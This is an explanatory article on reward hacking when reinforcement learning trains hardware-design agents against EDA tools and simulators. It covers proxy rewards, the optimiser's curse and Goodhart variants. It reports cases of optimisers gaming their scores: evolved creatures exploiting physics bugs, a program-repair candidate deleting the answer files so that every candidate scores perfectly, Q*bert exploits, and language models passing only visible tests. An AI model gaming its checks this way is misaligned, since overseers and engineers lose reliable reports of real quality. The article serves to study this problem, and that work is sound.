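# Reward hacking against engineering simulators in reinforcement-learned hardware design

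## What is a hardware-design agent rewarded for, and what does the reward leave out?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent produces an output and receives a numerical grade, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Researchers have trained agents to write circuit code, arrange the blocks of a chip, choose transistor sizes and shape electromagnetic devices. Building every trial design would take far too long, so the reward comes from engineering software. For chips, this is electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and check chips. For antennas and optical parts, it is usually a field solver, which computes electric and magnetic fields by solving Maxwell's equations approximately.

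Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving, or even while harming, what the people who set the reward wanted to measure. In hardware, the result would be a design that has an excellent score but, once manufactured, performs worse than its rivals or does not work at all. How this could happen depends on what the software computes at each stage, and following one small circuit from start to finish is the easiest way to see it.

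### From code to chip

LibreLane is an open-source system that chains electronic design automation (EDA) tools together. Its *Newcomers' Tutorial* uses a 32-bit multiplier named PM32, which starts as two short files of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The code is at register-transfer level (RTL), meaning that it describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. PM32 loads one number into a register, shifts it out one bit at a time, accumulates the product, and signals that it has finished when a counter reaches 64.

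The first check is simulation. A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, which takes seconds for a block this small. Simulation at this stage models every signal as a clean 0 or 1 that arrives on time, and it checks only the chosen inputs. PM32 multiplies two 32-bit numbers, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and no test covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Equivalence checking can cover the rest by proving mathematically that two circuits behave alike, either for all inputs or up to a stated number of clock cycles, but it needs a second circuit that the engineer already trusts.

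The next step is synthesis, which automatically translates RTL into a network of logic gates. In the tutorial for OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, synthesising a very small example block takes two seconds. The tools then use the gates to estimate power, performance (how fast the clock can run) and area, or PPA. The gates have no positions yet, so the lengths of the wires between them are still guesswork.

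The figures also depend heavily on the tools that produce them. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compares an open-source flow with a commercial one on the same RTL and timing constraints. For a small controller, the open-source flow gave 0.029 mm² and 4.37 mW, while the commercial flow gave 0.019 mm² and 2.00 mW, so the open-source version had 53% more area and used 118% more power. The comparison covers only two digital blocks, and the power figures are estimates from simulated switching. Still, an area figure for a piece of RTL means little without the name of the tool that turned the RTL into gates.

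Layout turns the network of gates into shapes on a chip. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work into five steps that depend closely on one another:

- Floorplanning reserves regions for the large blocks and fixes where the pins go.
- Power planning lays out the grid that supplies current.
- Placement gives every cell a legal position.
- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock to all registers at nearly the same moment.
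- Routing draws the remaining wires on the metal layers.

On the example block, OpenROAD logged one second for the main placement step, eight for the clock tree and ten for routing. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) found that routing dominated the run time of a larger image-compression circuit in every configuration it timed.

Because routing is slow, placement tools estimate wire length before any wire exists. The usual estimate, as Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect. Leaving aside a constant for the grid, that is

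$$(x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min}).$$

For two points with nothing in between, the formula gives the length of the shortest wire that runs only horizontally and vertically. A wire that has to detour around a crowded region is longer, but the formula does not account for crowding. The length it gives is a typical proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and that the optimiser works on instead of the one that matters.

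Sign-off is the final set of checks, run with the most trusted tools, that a design must pass before manufacture. LibreLane runs four on PM32. The design-rule check (DRC) tests whether the layout's shapes obey the manufacturer's geometric rules, such as the minimum spacing between two pieces of metal. The manufacturer supplies these rules in a file called a rule deck. LibreLane runs this check with two different programs because each catches errors that the other misses. The layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) derives a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the intended one. An antenna check looks for long wires that could collect charge during fabrication and damage a transistor; the tutorial's sample report lists two wires at 1.43 and 1.28 times the permitted ratio.

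The remaining check, static timing analysis, adds up the delays along every path through the circuit. A signal that arrives too late for the next clock tick causes a setup violation. A signal that changes too soon after the tick, before the receiving register has captured the old value, causes a hold violation. The margin by which a signal meets either limit is called slack, and the sum of the shortfalls is the total negative slack (TNS), which should be zero. LibreLane repeats the analysis at nine corners, each a combination of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. PM32 has a clock period of 25 nanoseconds and passes at all nine. Its smallest setup slack is 16.2 nanoseconds, with slow transistors at 100 °C and low voltage. Its smallest hold slack is 0.11 nanoseconds, with fast transistors at −40 °C and high voltage.

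The timing results depend on the tool's delay models for cells and wires. A multiplier that returned wrong products could pass just as easily as a correct one, because timing analysis, in the tutorial's words, "tells nothing about the correctness of that function". A design can also reach a final layout without meeting its timing constraints. OpenROAD's worked example, a small processor core, finishes with a worst slack of −0.99 nanoseconds.

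After sign-off, the design team sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Months later the chips come back and engineers measure them. This is the only step that tests the physical chips, and it too covers only the chips, voltages and temperatures that the engineers try.

### Why the reward comes from a fast tool

In reinforcement learning, the state is the agent's current situation, an action is a choice it can make there, the reward is a number it receives, and the policy gives each action a probability in each state. For an agent that writes RTL, the state is the specification plus the code so far, an action adds the next piece of code, and the policy is a language model. For Google's placement agent, an action places one large block on a grid. The reward typically arrives once the design is complete and the tools have run. Training then adjusts the policy to make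 choices that led to high reward more probable. A property that does not affect the reward does not systematically influence the policy, however much an engineer cares about it.

Reinforcement learning requires many scored designs. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimated that they needed hundreds of thousands of examples, so they wanted a reward that takes a few milliseconds to compute. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) gives the same reason for rewarding estimated wire length and congestion. Training language models also requires many scores. In *SiliconGym*, a training environment for hardware agents, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write more efficient RTL. Two 200-update runs used 723 and 885 batches of answers. If every batch held 256 answers, as the first did, the runs scored roughly 185,000 and 227,000 designs.

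More faithful scores take longer to compute. In the NVIDIA paper *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that a PPA reward can take days or weeks, depending on the size of the design and how closely the evaluation follows sign-off. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists shared manufacturing runs at TSMC, in which several customers split the cost of a batch. Tiny Tapeout offers shared runs to hobbyists and students, with hundreds of small designs in each.

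| What produces the result | Time for one result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling, simulating and synthesising one small module | 1.6–1.8 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| RTL to layout for a small processor core | about 8 minutes | OpenROAD |
| A full chip, as far as initial placement | 3.7–3.9 hours | Zhang and colleagues |
| Commercial tools' evaluation of one placement | many hours, sometimes over a day | Mirhoseini and colleagues |
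| PPA evaluation close to sign-off | up to days or weeks | Yu and colleagues |
| Manufacture at 28 nanometres | about 12 weeks | Europractice |
| Manufacture at 7 nanometres | about 4 months | Europractice |
| A small design on a shared hobbyist run | about 6 months | Tiny Tapeout |

The reward comes from the early, fast steps of the design flow because later ones take too long. Evaluating 185,000 answers at 1.7 seconds each takes about 87 hours of tool time, or under three hours on 32 parallel workers. At eight minutes each, it would take one machine nearly three years. Basing the reward on manufactured chips would be impractical even if the factory made each batch all at once, since 200 updates with a 12-week wait for each would take 46 years.

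### Where the score and the chip come apart

A design can score well and disappoint for three different reasons. One is estimate error: the fast tool's figure differs from what a slower and more trusted tool reports. During training in SiliconGym, the model replaced an 8-bit multiplier built from shifts and additions with Verilog's plain multiplication sign. Zhang and colleagues multiplied power, area and delay together, relative to the original design, so that 1.00 means no change and lower is better. The open-source tools gave the new version 0.26, an improvement of 74%. A commercial synthesis tool gave it 1.02, slightly worse than the original. Neither figure is a bug. Each describes the gates that one particular tool produced, and a company that builds with the commercial tool gets nothing from the rewrite. (The commercial tool is itself short of sign-off, so the true figure could differ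 again.)

A reward is missing a check when it does not test a property that the chip needs. Zhang and colleagues re-examined candidate rewrites that had passed simulation. One shrank a counter from 28 bits to 21 and added a line giving it a starting value, and the measured area fell by 10.9%. The counter starts from that value in simulation, but on a manufactured chip of this type, registers power up in an arbitrary state unless a reset circuit sets them. The rules for such chips therefore do not allow a design to rely on the line. A simulation test that starts from that value still passes.

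Sign-off error occurs when the trusted model itself differs from the manufactured part. Efabless organised shared manufacturing runs for open-source chip designs. Jeff (2021), in *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects*, warned its customers that older versions of OpenLane, LibreLane's predecessor, could report a design as successfully completed even though it had timing faults that would stop the chip working. More than 40 people had delivered designs that passed design-rule checks (DRC). Efabless' *Checking MPW Submissions for Timing Violations* (2021) links the timing faults to how the software calculated the wires' resistance and capacitance and identified violations after layout. Hold violations were among the likely faults. Slowing the clock can rescue a chip with a setup violation but, as Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* notes, it does not help with a hold violation. A better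 timing tool could have found these faults before manufacture, but when every available tool shares the same wrong model, the fault shows up only in the manufactured chip.

### What counts as reward hacking

The Efabless faults were modelling errors, which engineers have always had to deal with. The software was wrong about ordinary designs made by people, and no agent caused the faults. Reward hacking requires more than modelling error, although its formal definition is looser than one might expect.

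Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two reward functions, one to be thought of as the proxy and the other as the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average under the first, and J₂(π) for the total under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

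Two rewards form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse, so the pair is hackable. If it is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom, the reward still leaves out the kitchen, but no change of policy raises the robot's reward while making the owner worse off.

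The two scores for the 8-bit multiplier already meet the definition of hackable, because they rank two policies in opposite orders. A policy that writes the multiplication sign scores better than one that writes shifts and additions with the open-source tools, but slightly worse with the commercial tool. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy may be any rule, including one that chooses at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one is constant. There can be exceptions when the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, but a simulator that only approximates reality should be presumed hackable.

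*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects to this definition because knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy performs well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a stricter definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy drives the true reward below the base policy's level. For chips, this would mean comparing the agent's designs with those of the starting model or of human engineers, on a measure better than the reward. The definition would miss an agent that greatly improved the true reward and then lost half of that improvement by exploiting the proxy.

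A more practical sign appears during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for consecutive optimisation steps between which the policy's proxy score Ĵ rises while its independently assessed performance J falls.

The same work warns that this does not catch every exploit, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without changing quality. The working test for reward hacking, as opposed to modelling error, is therefore that the score keeps rising under optimisation while an independent measure stalls or falls. The measure has to come from outside the reward: a different tool, a formal proof, tests that the agent never saw, or the chip itself. It also has to be sensitive enough to move, because a pass/fail test that every design already passes will stall whatever the agent does.

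The gap between score and quality, g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), helps separate the two cases, provided both are on the same scale. Suppose a timing tool reports every design as 10 picoseconds faster than it is. The gap is then the same before and after training, and it does not change which design ranks highest. If the gap instead widens from the starting policy π₀ to the trained one, so that g(π) − g(π₀) grows, optimisation is favouring designs that the tool overrates by more. Selection alone can widen the gap somewhat for statistical reasons, even when no policy has learned anything. Detecting these changes requires tracking both Ĵ and J, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics separately from the reward.

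Much of the available evidence falls short of this test, though it is still useful. A disagreement between two tools about a fixed design, as in the comparison by Freitas and colleagues, shows a discrepancy that an optimiser could benefit from. When an optimised design scores well and then fails an independent check, the optimiser has benefited from such a discrepancy, perhaps by luck. To show that a policy learned to seek out the discrepancy, a study needs to track training over time and find that exploits become more common or that the independent measure falls behind as the score rises.

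The 8-bit multiplier came from a model in training, and the open-source tools greatly overrated it, but the averages for that training run do not look like reward hacking. On the 24 designs that Zhang and colleagues could compare throughout the run, combined power, area and delay (lower is better) went from 106.04% to 106.11% of the reference under the open-source tools, which supplied the reward, and from 101.56% to 101.19% under the commercial ones. The training score hardly moved, and the independent score improved slightly. With one run and so few designs, this is weak evidence in either direction, but it does not support the idea that the model was learning to exploit errors in its tools.

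Sometimes there is no independent measure. Yu and colleagues had a language model revise hardware code repeatedly until it passed each benchmark's own tests, and the overall pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first round to 100%. The model could read the test output between attempts, and the same tests decided success. They caution that a pass can mean only that the code "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces", and that existing benchmarks for RTL agents generally cannot detect when this happens. It is therefore unclear whether any of the increase came from reward hacking. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, any exploit would have come from search and would not show what training teaches a policy to do.

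## Why does an optimiser find a simulator's errors?

Picking the highest-scoring design from many favours designs that the simulator overrates, even without any learning and even if the simulator is right on average. A high score can come from a good design, an overestimate or both, and the top score in a long list usually comes from both. Engineers who build the top design should therefore expect it to perform worse than its score predicts. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

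### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Write each design's score as its true quality plus an error, s = q + e, and suppose that each design's error averages zero. Let w be the design with the highest score and b the design that is really the best. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, b's score is right on average, and b is at least as good as w. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[s_w] \ge \mathbb{E}[s_b] = q_b \ge \mathbb{E}[q_w].$$

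The winner's error is therefore zero or positive on average, and it is strictly positive whenever errors can change which design comes top.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely error. This average overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is still 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Errors therefore matter most when options are nearly tied, as designs are once an optimiser has discarded the poor ones.

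For a larger search, suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across designs, with mean zero and standard deviations σq and σe. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σe²), so the best of N scores averages m(N) × √(σq² + σe²), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, error accounts for the same share of a high score as it does of the variance, σe² / (σq² + σe²). Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected error:

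$$\mathbb{E}[e_w] = m(N)\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

For 10,000 designs, m is about 3.85. With σq = 1 and σe = 0.5, the winner scores about 4.30 and is worth about 3.44. With a less accurate tool, where σe = 1, the winner scores higher, at about 5.44, but is worth only about 2.72, so half of its score is error. Searching a million designs raises m to about 4.86, and the less accurate tool's winner is worth about 3.44. In this example, halving the tool's error improves the winner as much as searching a hundred times as many designs.

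Most engineering simulators return the same result every time they run the same design, so the randomness comes from which designs the search tries. Running the winning design through the same simulator again only reproduces the error.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each score towards the average, and pulls less reliable scores further. With σe = 1, every score shrinks by half, so 5.44 becomes 2.72 and the average disappointment disappears. But the adjustment does not produce a better design, because halving every score leaves the same design ranked first. It changes the choice only when the tool is less reliable for some designs than for others.

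### When more search makes the design worse

In the normal case, the winner's quality keeps rising with N, though more slowly than its score. This depends on errors being moderate, and software bugs often cause large ones.

Take the more accurate tool from the example (σe = 0.5) and add a bug that gives 10 extra points to one design in 10,000, regardless of its quality. The averages become:

| Designs searched | Score without the bug | True quality without the bug | Score with the bug | True quality with the bug |
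|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 1.4 |

A short search rarely finds a design that triggers the bug. A search of 10,000 designs finds at least one 63% of the time, and the winner is then usually an unremarkable design to which the bug has added 10 points. Between the last two rows, the score nearly doubles while the true quality falls by almost half. Among a million designs, about a hundred trigger the bug, so the search can pick a good one from among them, but the winner's true quality is still only about 2.2.

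If errors have no such fixed size, the recovery may never come. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a search that accepts only designs scoring at least t, and ask what happens as t rises. They prove that if the error is independent of quality, heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then

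$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\,q \mid q+e \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[q].$$

As scores increase without limit, the designs that reach them become no better than designs picked at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the same search raises quality without bound.

When a design's score is the sum of its quality and the simulator's error, and both are normally distributed with equal spread, a score of 6 is much more likely to come from 3 and 3 than from 6 and 0. A high score is therefore evidence of some real quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, one huge error is the more likely explanation for a high score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

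Light tails are not a guarantee either, because the favourable result also assumes that error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the score is exact for outstanding designs and noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. As the score threshold rises, almost every design that passes it is an ordinary one with an error that inflated its score. A simulator that is least accurate on mediocre designs could mislead a search even without any dramatic bugs.

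Measurement is needed to determine whether engineering simulators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that grade text, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This result is weak evidence about circuit simulators, because their errors come from numerical methods and missing physics.

### Leaving the region where the simulator works

The normal model also assumes that errors look the same however far the search goes. Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen. It calls the optimiser's curse *regressional* Goodhart and argues that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.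 *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an approximation can fail in unusual cases. It may leave out terms that are tiny in ordinary cases but grow in unusual ones, or the system may behave differently beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Either could happen to a simulator that engineers have calibrated on the transistors and wires they normally draw. The simulator's score does not keep the optimiser's search close to those shapes.

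Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and alter the best-scoring candidates, have produced examples of both. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. The physics program used Euler's method, which computes the forces at one moment and applies them unchanged until the next time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when a body part moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated error added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

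In another case, Cheney and others evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step according to the robot's number of cells, with larger steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution cut the bodies down to a few cells. With the larger steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and applied a corrective force to push them out. This force made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. The design determined the simulator's accuracy, so the search could lower the accuracy by changing the design.

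In a 1997 experiment, Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, with a better score for less mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value exceeded the program's numeric limit and rolled over to zero, so the program recorded no stress.

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such cases occur but not how often. It does suggest that the fault lay in the simulators: after Sims repaired the bugs, the same method evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Evolution also differs from picking the best of 10,000 independent draws because it builds each generation on the last. A creature that scores slightly higher by twitching slightly can have descendants that twitch faster. Such a search can reach an exploit that random sampling would almost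 never hit, provided that partial versions of the exploit also raise the score.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two further variants. In *causal* Goodhart, an action changes the link between measure and goal. Lehman and colleagues report a case from automated program repair, where programs were scored by the difference between their output and the correct output stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals works against the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against an imperfect grader, describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies but says later ones might not be.

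### Designs on the edge of the rules

Hardware has many requirements that a design either meets or fails, such as a minimum spacing or a timing deadline. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) notes that the best solution usually lies on the boundary of what the requirements allow. When exceeding a requirement lowers the score, the optimiser can improve the score by giving up the excess margin. A 1% error in a power estimate makes a chip slightly worse than promised, but with no margin left, the same error in a timing estimate can make it miss its deadline.

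Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, using a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a launch. They maximised the working life of one satellite, subject to limits including its propellant, its time to reach orbit and the mass at launch. The optimal design had a working life of 20.43 years and was exactly at that satellite's propellant and time limits. When they varied 18 uncertain quantities, including thruster performance and fuel gauge accuracy, the design broke the time limit in 50.45% of cases and the propellant limit in 50.30%. It almost never broke the limits it had not reached.

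Even odds are what one should expect, since an error that is equally likely to go either way pushes a design on the boundary over it half the time. The size of the error hardly matters. Both quantities varied by less than 1.5% of their average. The two limits also depend on almost entirely separate uncertainties, so only about a quarter of such satellites would meet both. (Backing off from each limit by three standard deviations nearly removed the failures, at a cost of about a year of working life.)

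On a chip, an optimiser that saves power wherever a signal has time to spare will push many paths towards the deadline. If ten paths sat exactly at the deadline and their errors were independent, all ten would meet it on only one chip in 1,024. The odds are better for real paths because they share manufacturing conditions, so their delays tend to rise and fall together.

Obeying a design rule can require wider spacing, which takes up area, or faster gates, which use more power. A design that breaks the rule can therefore outscore every design that obeys it. If the checker misses a few illegal designs, the optimiser will tend to select them over legal ones.

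### What a trained policy adds

A search that optimises one design at a time starts again for each new design, while a reinforcement-learned policy keeps what it learned in training. If one design in 10,000 exploits a simulator error, each new search needs about 10,000 attempts to find such a design. A policy that has learned to produce the exploit half the time needs about two.

Training favours this kind of reuse because it strongly reinforces exploits with unusually high scores. An error that recurs wherever a certain structure appears pushes the policy in the same direction every time. A numerical accident that raises the score of one particular layout doesn't help on the next, and such accidents tend to cancel out over many training tasks. For example, if the open-source tools that overrated the rewritten 8-bit multiplier also overrate other multipliers, a policy could exploit that error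 on circuits it had never seen. A policy trained on many designs may therefore be less prone to exploiting flukes than a search on one design, but more prone to exploiting systematic errors.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the optimiser's curse to policies. They train a robot's controller in n simulators whose physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, come from some probability distribution. Let J(θ, ξ) be the return of a policy with settings θ in one simulator, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n simulators. Then

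$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \ge 0.$$

On average, the best return that training appears to achieve is at least as high as the best return that any policy could really achieve across that distribution. The overestimate does not grow as n increases, and may shrink. The proof covers only uncertainty in parameter values, so it does not address errors that could arise when a simulator leaves out some of the physics. It also concerns only overestimation, and would hold even for a policy that had never specialised in any error.

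In Lehman and colleagues' collection, the clearest case of a policy repeating an exploit comes from the video game Q\*bert. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train a neural network that chose each move. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level, but the game did not advance to the next. The platforms blinked and points kept accumulating, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. In a second exploit, the network lured an enemy off the edge, collected the points without losing a life, and repeated this until the time limit. The repetition happened within one game, so it doesn't show whether the trick would work in a new one.

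Training can reinforce only behaviour the policy has already tried, so a rare exploit may go undiscovered for a long time. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies, and that better optimisation can then suddenly change behaviour. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had used as a standard test. With a more effective training method, the robot learned to cartwheel, which outperformed all earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator.

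## Does a better placement score mean a better chip?

Macro placement means deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memories, go. Google described a reinforcement-learning agent for this task in *Nature* in 2021, published code for it as Circuit Training in 2022, and now calls the method AlphaChip. The agent learns from a quick estimate of a layout's quality, made before the wires are routed. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested that estimate by routing the layouts and measuring the results. They reconstructed the parts of the method that Google had not published and ran the first comparisons in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Their larger follow-up, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, uses newer code, longer training and chip technologies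 with smaller features.

### How the agent earns its reward

The method starts from a synthesised circuit and a rectangular canvas, which software first divides into a grid. A chip has too many small logic cells to place one by one in a fast loop, so the software groups them into clusters based on their connections and on rough positions from an earlier run of a commercial tool. In Google's public test circuit, a 7-nanometre version of the Ariane processor, 83,000 small cells become 799 clusters.

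The agent then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. Ariane has 133 macros, so a complete layout takes 133 decisions. Once all the macros are placed, the clusters start in the middle of the canvas, and a simple simulation moves them in steps while the macros and the chip's pins stay fixed. Connected items attract each other, more strongly the further apart they are, and overlapping items push each other away.

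Once the clusters have settled, the program computes the proxy cost:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}.$$

Lower is better, and the agent's reward is the negative of this number. The three parts work as follows:

- Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate for each connection, divided by the canvas's width plus height, and then averaged over all connections.
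- Density is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid cells.
- Congestion estimates how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the design uses. The program draws each connection in a simple pattern, such as an L between two grid cells, and adds the wiring space that macros block. It then averages the worst 5% of the horizontal and vertical values.

Google released the cluster placement and the cost calculation only as a compiled program, so the San Diego group had to work out both from the program's behaviour. According to TILOS's *Our Progress*, the project's public log, the group reconstructed the wirelength part of the cost calculation in July 2022.

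The weights of 0.5 come from advice that Google engineers gave the group. The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both density and congestion, while the public code's defaults are 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion.

The proxy cost formula has no term for timing or power. Cheng and colleagues point out that the proxy cost is nevertheless the only apparent link between the agent's training and the power, performance and area (PPA) it is supposed to improve. The formula favors short wires and uncrowded regions, which its designers could reasonably hope would lead to fast, efficient chips. How such factors affect the final PPA is still an open problem, according to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026).

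### Scores and measurements on nine test cases

Cheng and colleagues used three open-source designs for the updated assessment. Ariane has 133 macros and about 100,000 small cells, the four-core processor BlackParrot has 220 macros and 700,000 to 800,000 cells, and MemPool Group has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million cells. The team built each design in three technologies (an open 45-nanometre, an academic 7-nanometre and a commercial 12-nanometre from GlobalFoundries), for a total of nine test cases.

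The San Diego group compared seven placement methods, including three versions of AlphaChip. The first version trained from scratch on the test chip. The second started from weights that Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own AI chips, then trained further on the test chip (fine-tuning). The third started from weights that the group had pre-trained itself, and the group ran it only on Ariane.

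The fourth method, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout. It keeps those that lower the proxy cost and some that raise it, accepting cost-raising changes less often as the search goes on. The group ran 80 searches in parallel and regularly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. The remaining methods were RePlAce, an academic program that spreads blocks out as if they were electric charges; a commercial placer from the EDA company Cadence; and human experts. None of these three used Google's proxy cost as its objective.

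The group loaded every set of macro positions into Cadence's layout tool. The tool shifted the macros to legal positions, discarded any positions for the small cells and built the power grid. It then placed the cells, built the clock tree, routed the wires and optimised the routed design. The measurements taken at this point are called post-route metrics, and although they still come from software, they are much closer to sign-off than the proxy cost. (The circuit had earlier gone through a synthesis step that took the commercial placer's layout into account, which may give that placer a small advantage.)

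BlackParrot in 45 nanometres gave these results, ordered from best to worst proxy cost:

| Placement method | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203 |
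| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −322 |

Among the six methods, the layout with the best score has the worst timing, and the one with the worst score has the best timing. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the better score has the worse timing.

The components of the score help to explain this. For simulated annealing they are 0.054 for wirelength, 0.711 for density and 0.936 for congestion:

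$$0.054 + 0.5 \times 0.711 + 0.5 \times 0.936 = 0.878.$$

The human layout has the same wirelength component as the simulated annealing layout, 0.054. Its much worse total comes entirely from density (1.158) and congestion (1.260). Yet both layouts finished routing without breaking any design rules, so the human layout was routable despite its extra crowding. Its routed wires were about 10% shorter than those of simulated annealing. Severe congestion is harmful, but the proxy cost keeps rewarding lower congestion even when the layout is already routable, and here that further reduction affected the score more than anything else did.

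The estimate also depends on where the quick simulation puts the clusters, but the commercial tool then places every small cell again, so the estimated layout is never built. The commercial placer's and RePlAce's layouts have the same wirelength component, 0.050, but after routing, RePlAce's has 16% more wire.

The ranking also depends on the weights. With the *Nature* paper's weight of 0.01 for density and congestion, the commercial placer and simulated annealing nearly tie for first, with scores of about 0.069 and 0.070 (lower is better). The human layout rises from last place to fourth, and the two AlphaChip layouts fall to the bottom. This comparison only rescores finished layouts, and an optimiser using those weights would have produced different ones.

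### Where the pattern breaks down

The table reports one layout per method, and timing varies a lot between runs. In the first assessment, Cheng and colleagues ran an earlier version of simulated annealing six times with different random seeds on BlackParrot in 45 nanometres. The proxy costs all fell between 0.921 and 0.931, but TNS ranged from −473 to −1,881 nanoseconds. Another run could therefore easily reverse the order of simulated annealing and AlphaChip in the table. The advantage of the human and commercial layouts looks more reliable, because both have better timing than the best of those six runs.

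Across the nine test cases in the updated assessment, the human layout has both the worst score and the best or joint-best timing in five. The other four are less tidy:

- On MemPool in 12 nanometres, simulated annealing has the second-best score and the best timing of all.
- On BlackParrot in 7 nanometres, simulated annealing has the best score, and its TNS of −425 nanoseconds is far better than the −1,449 and −2,044 of the two AlphaChip versions, though the human and commercial layouts are better still.
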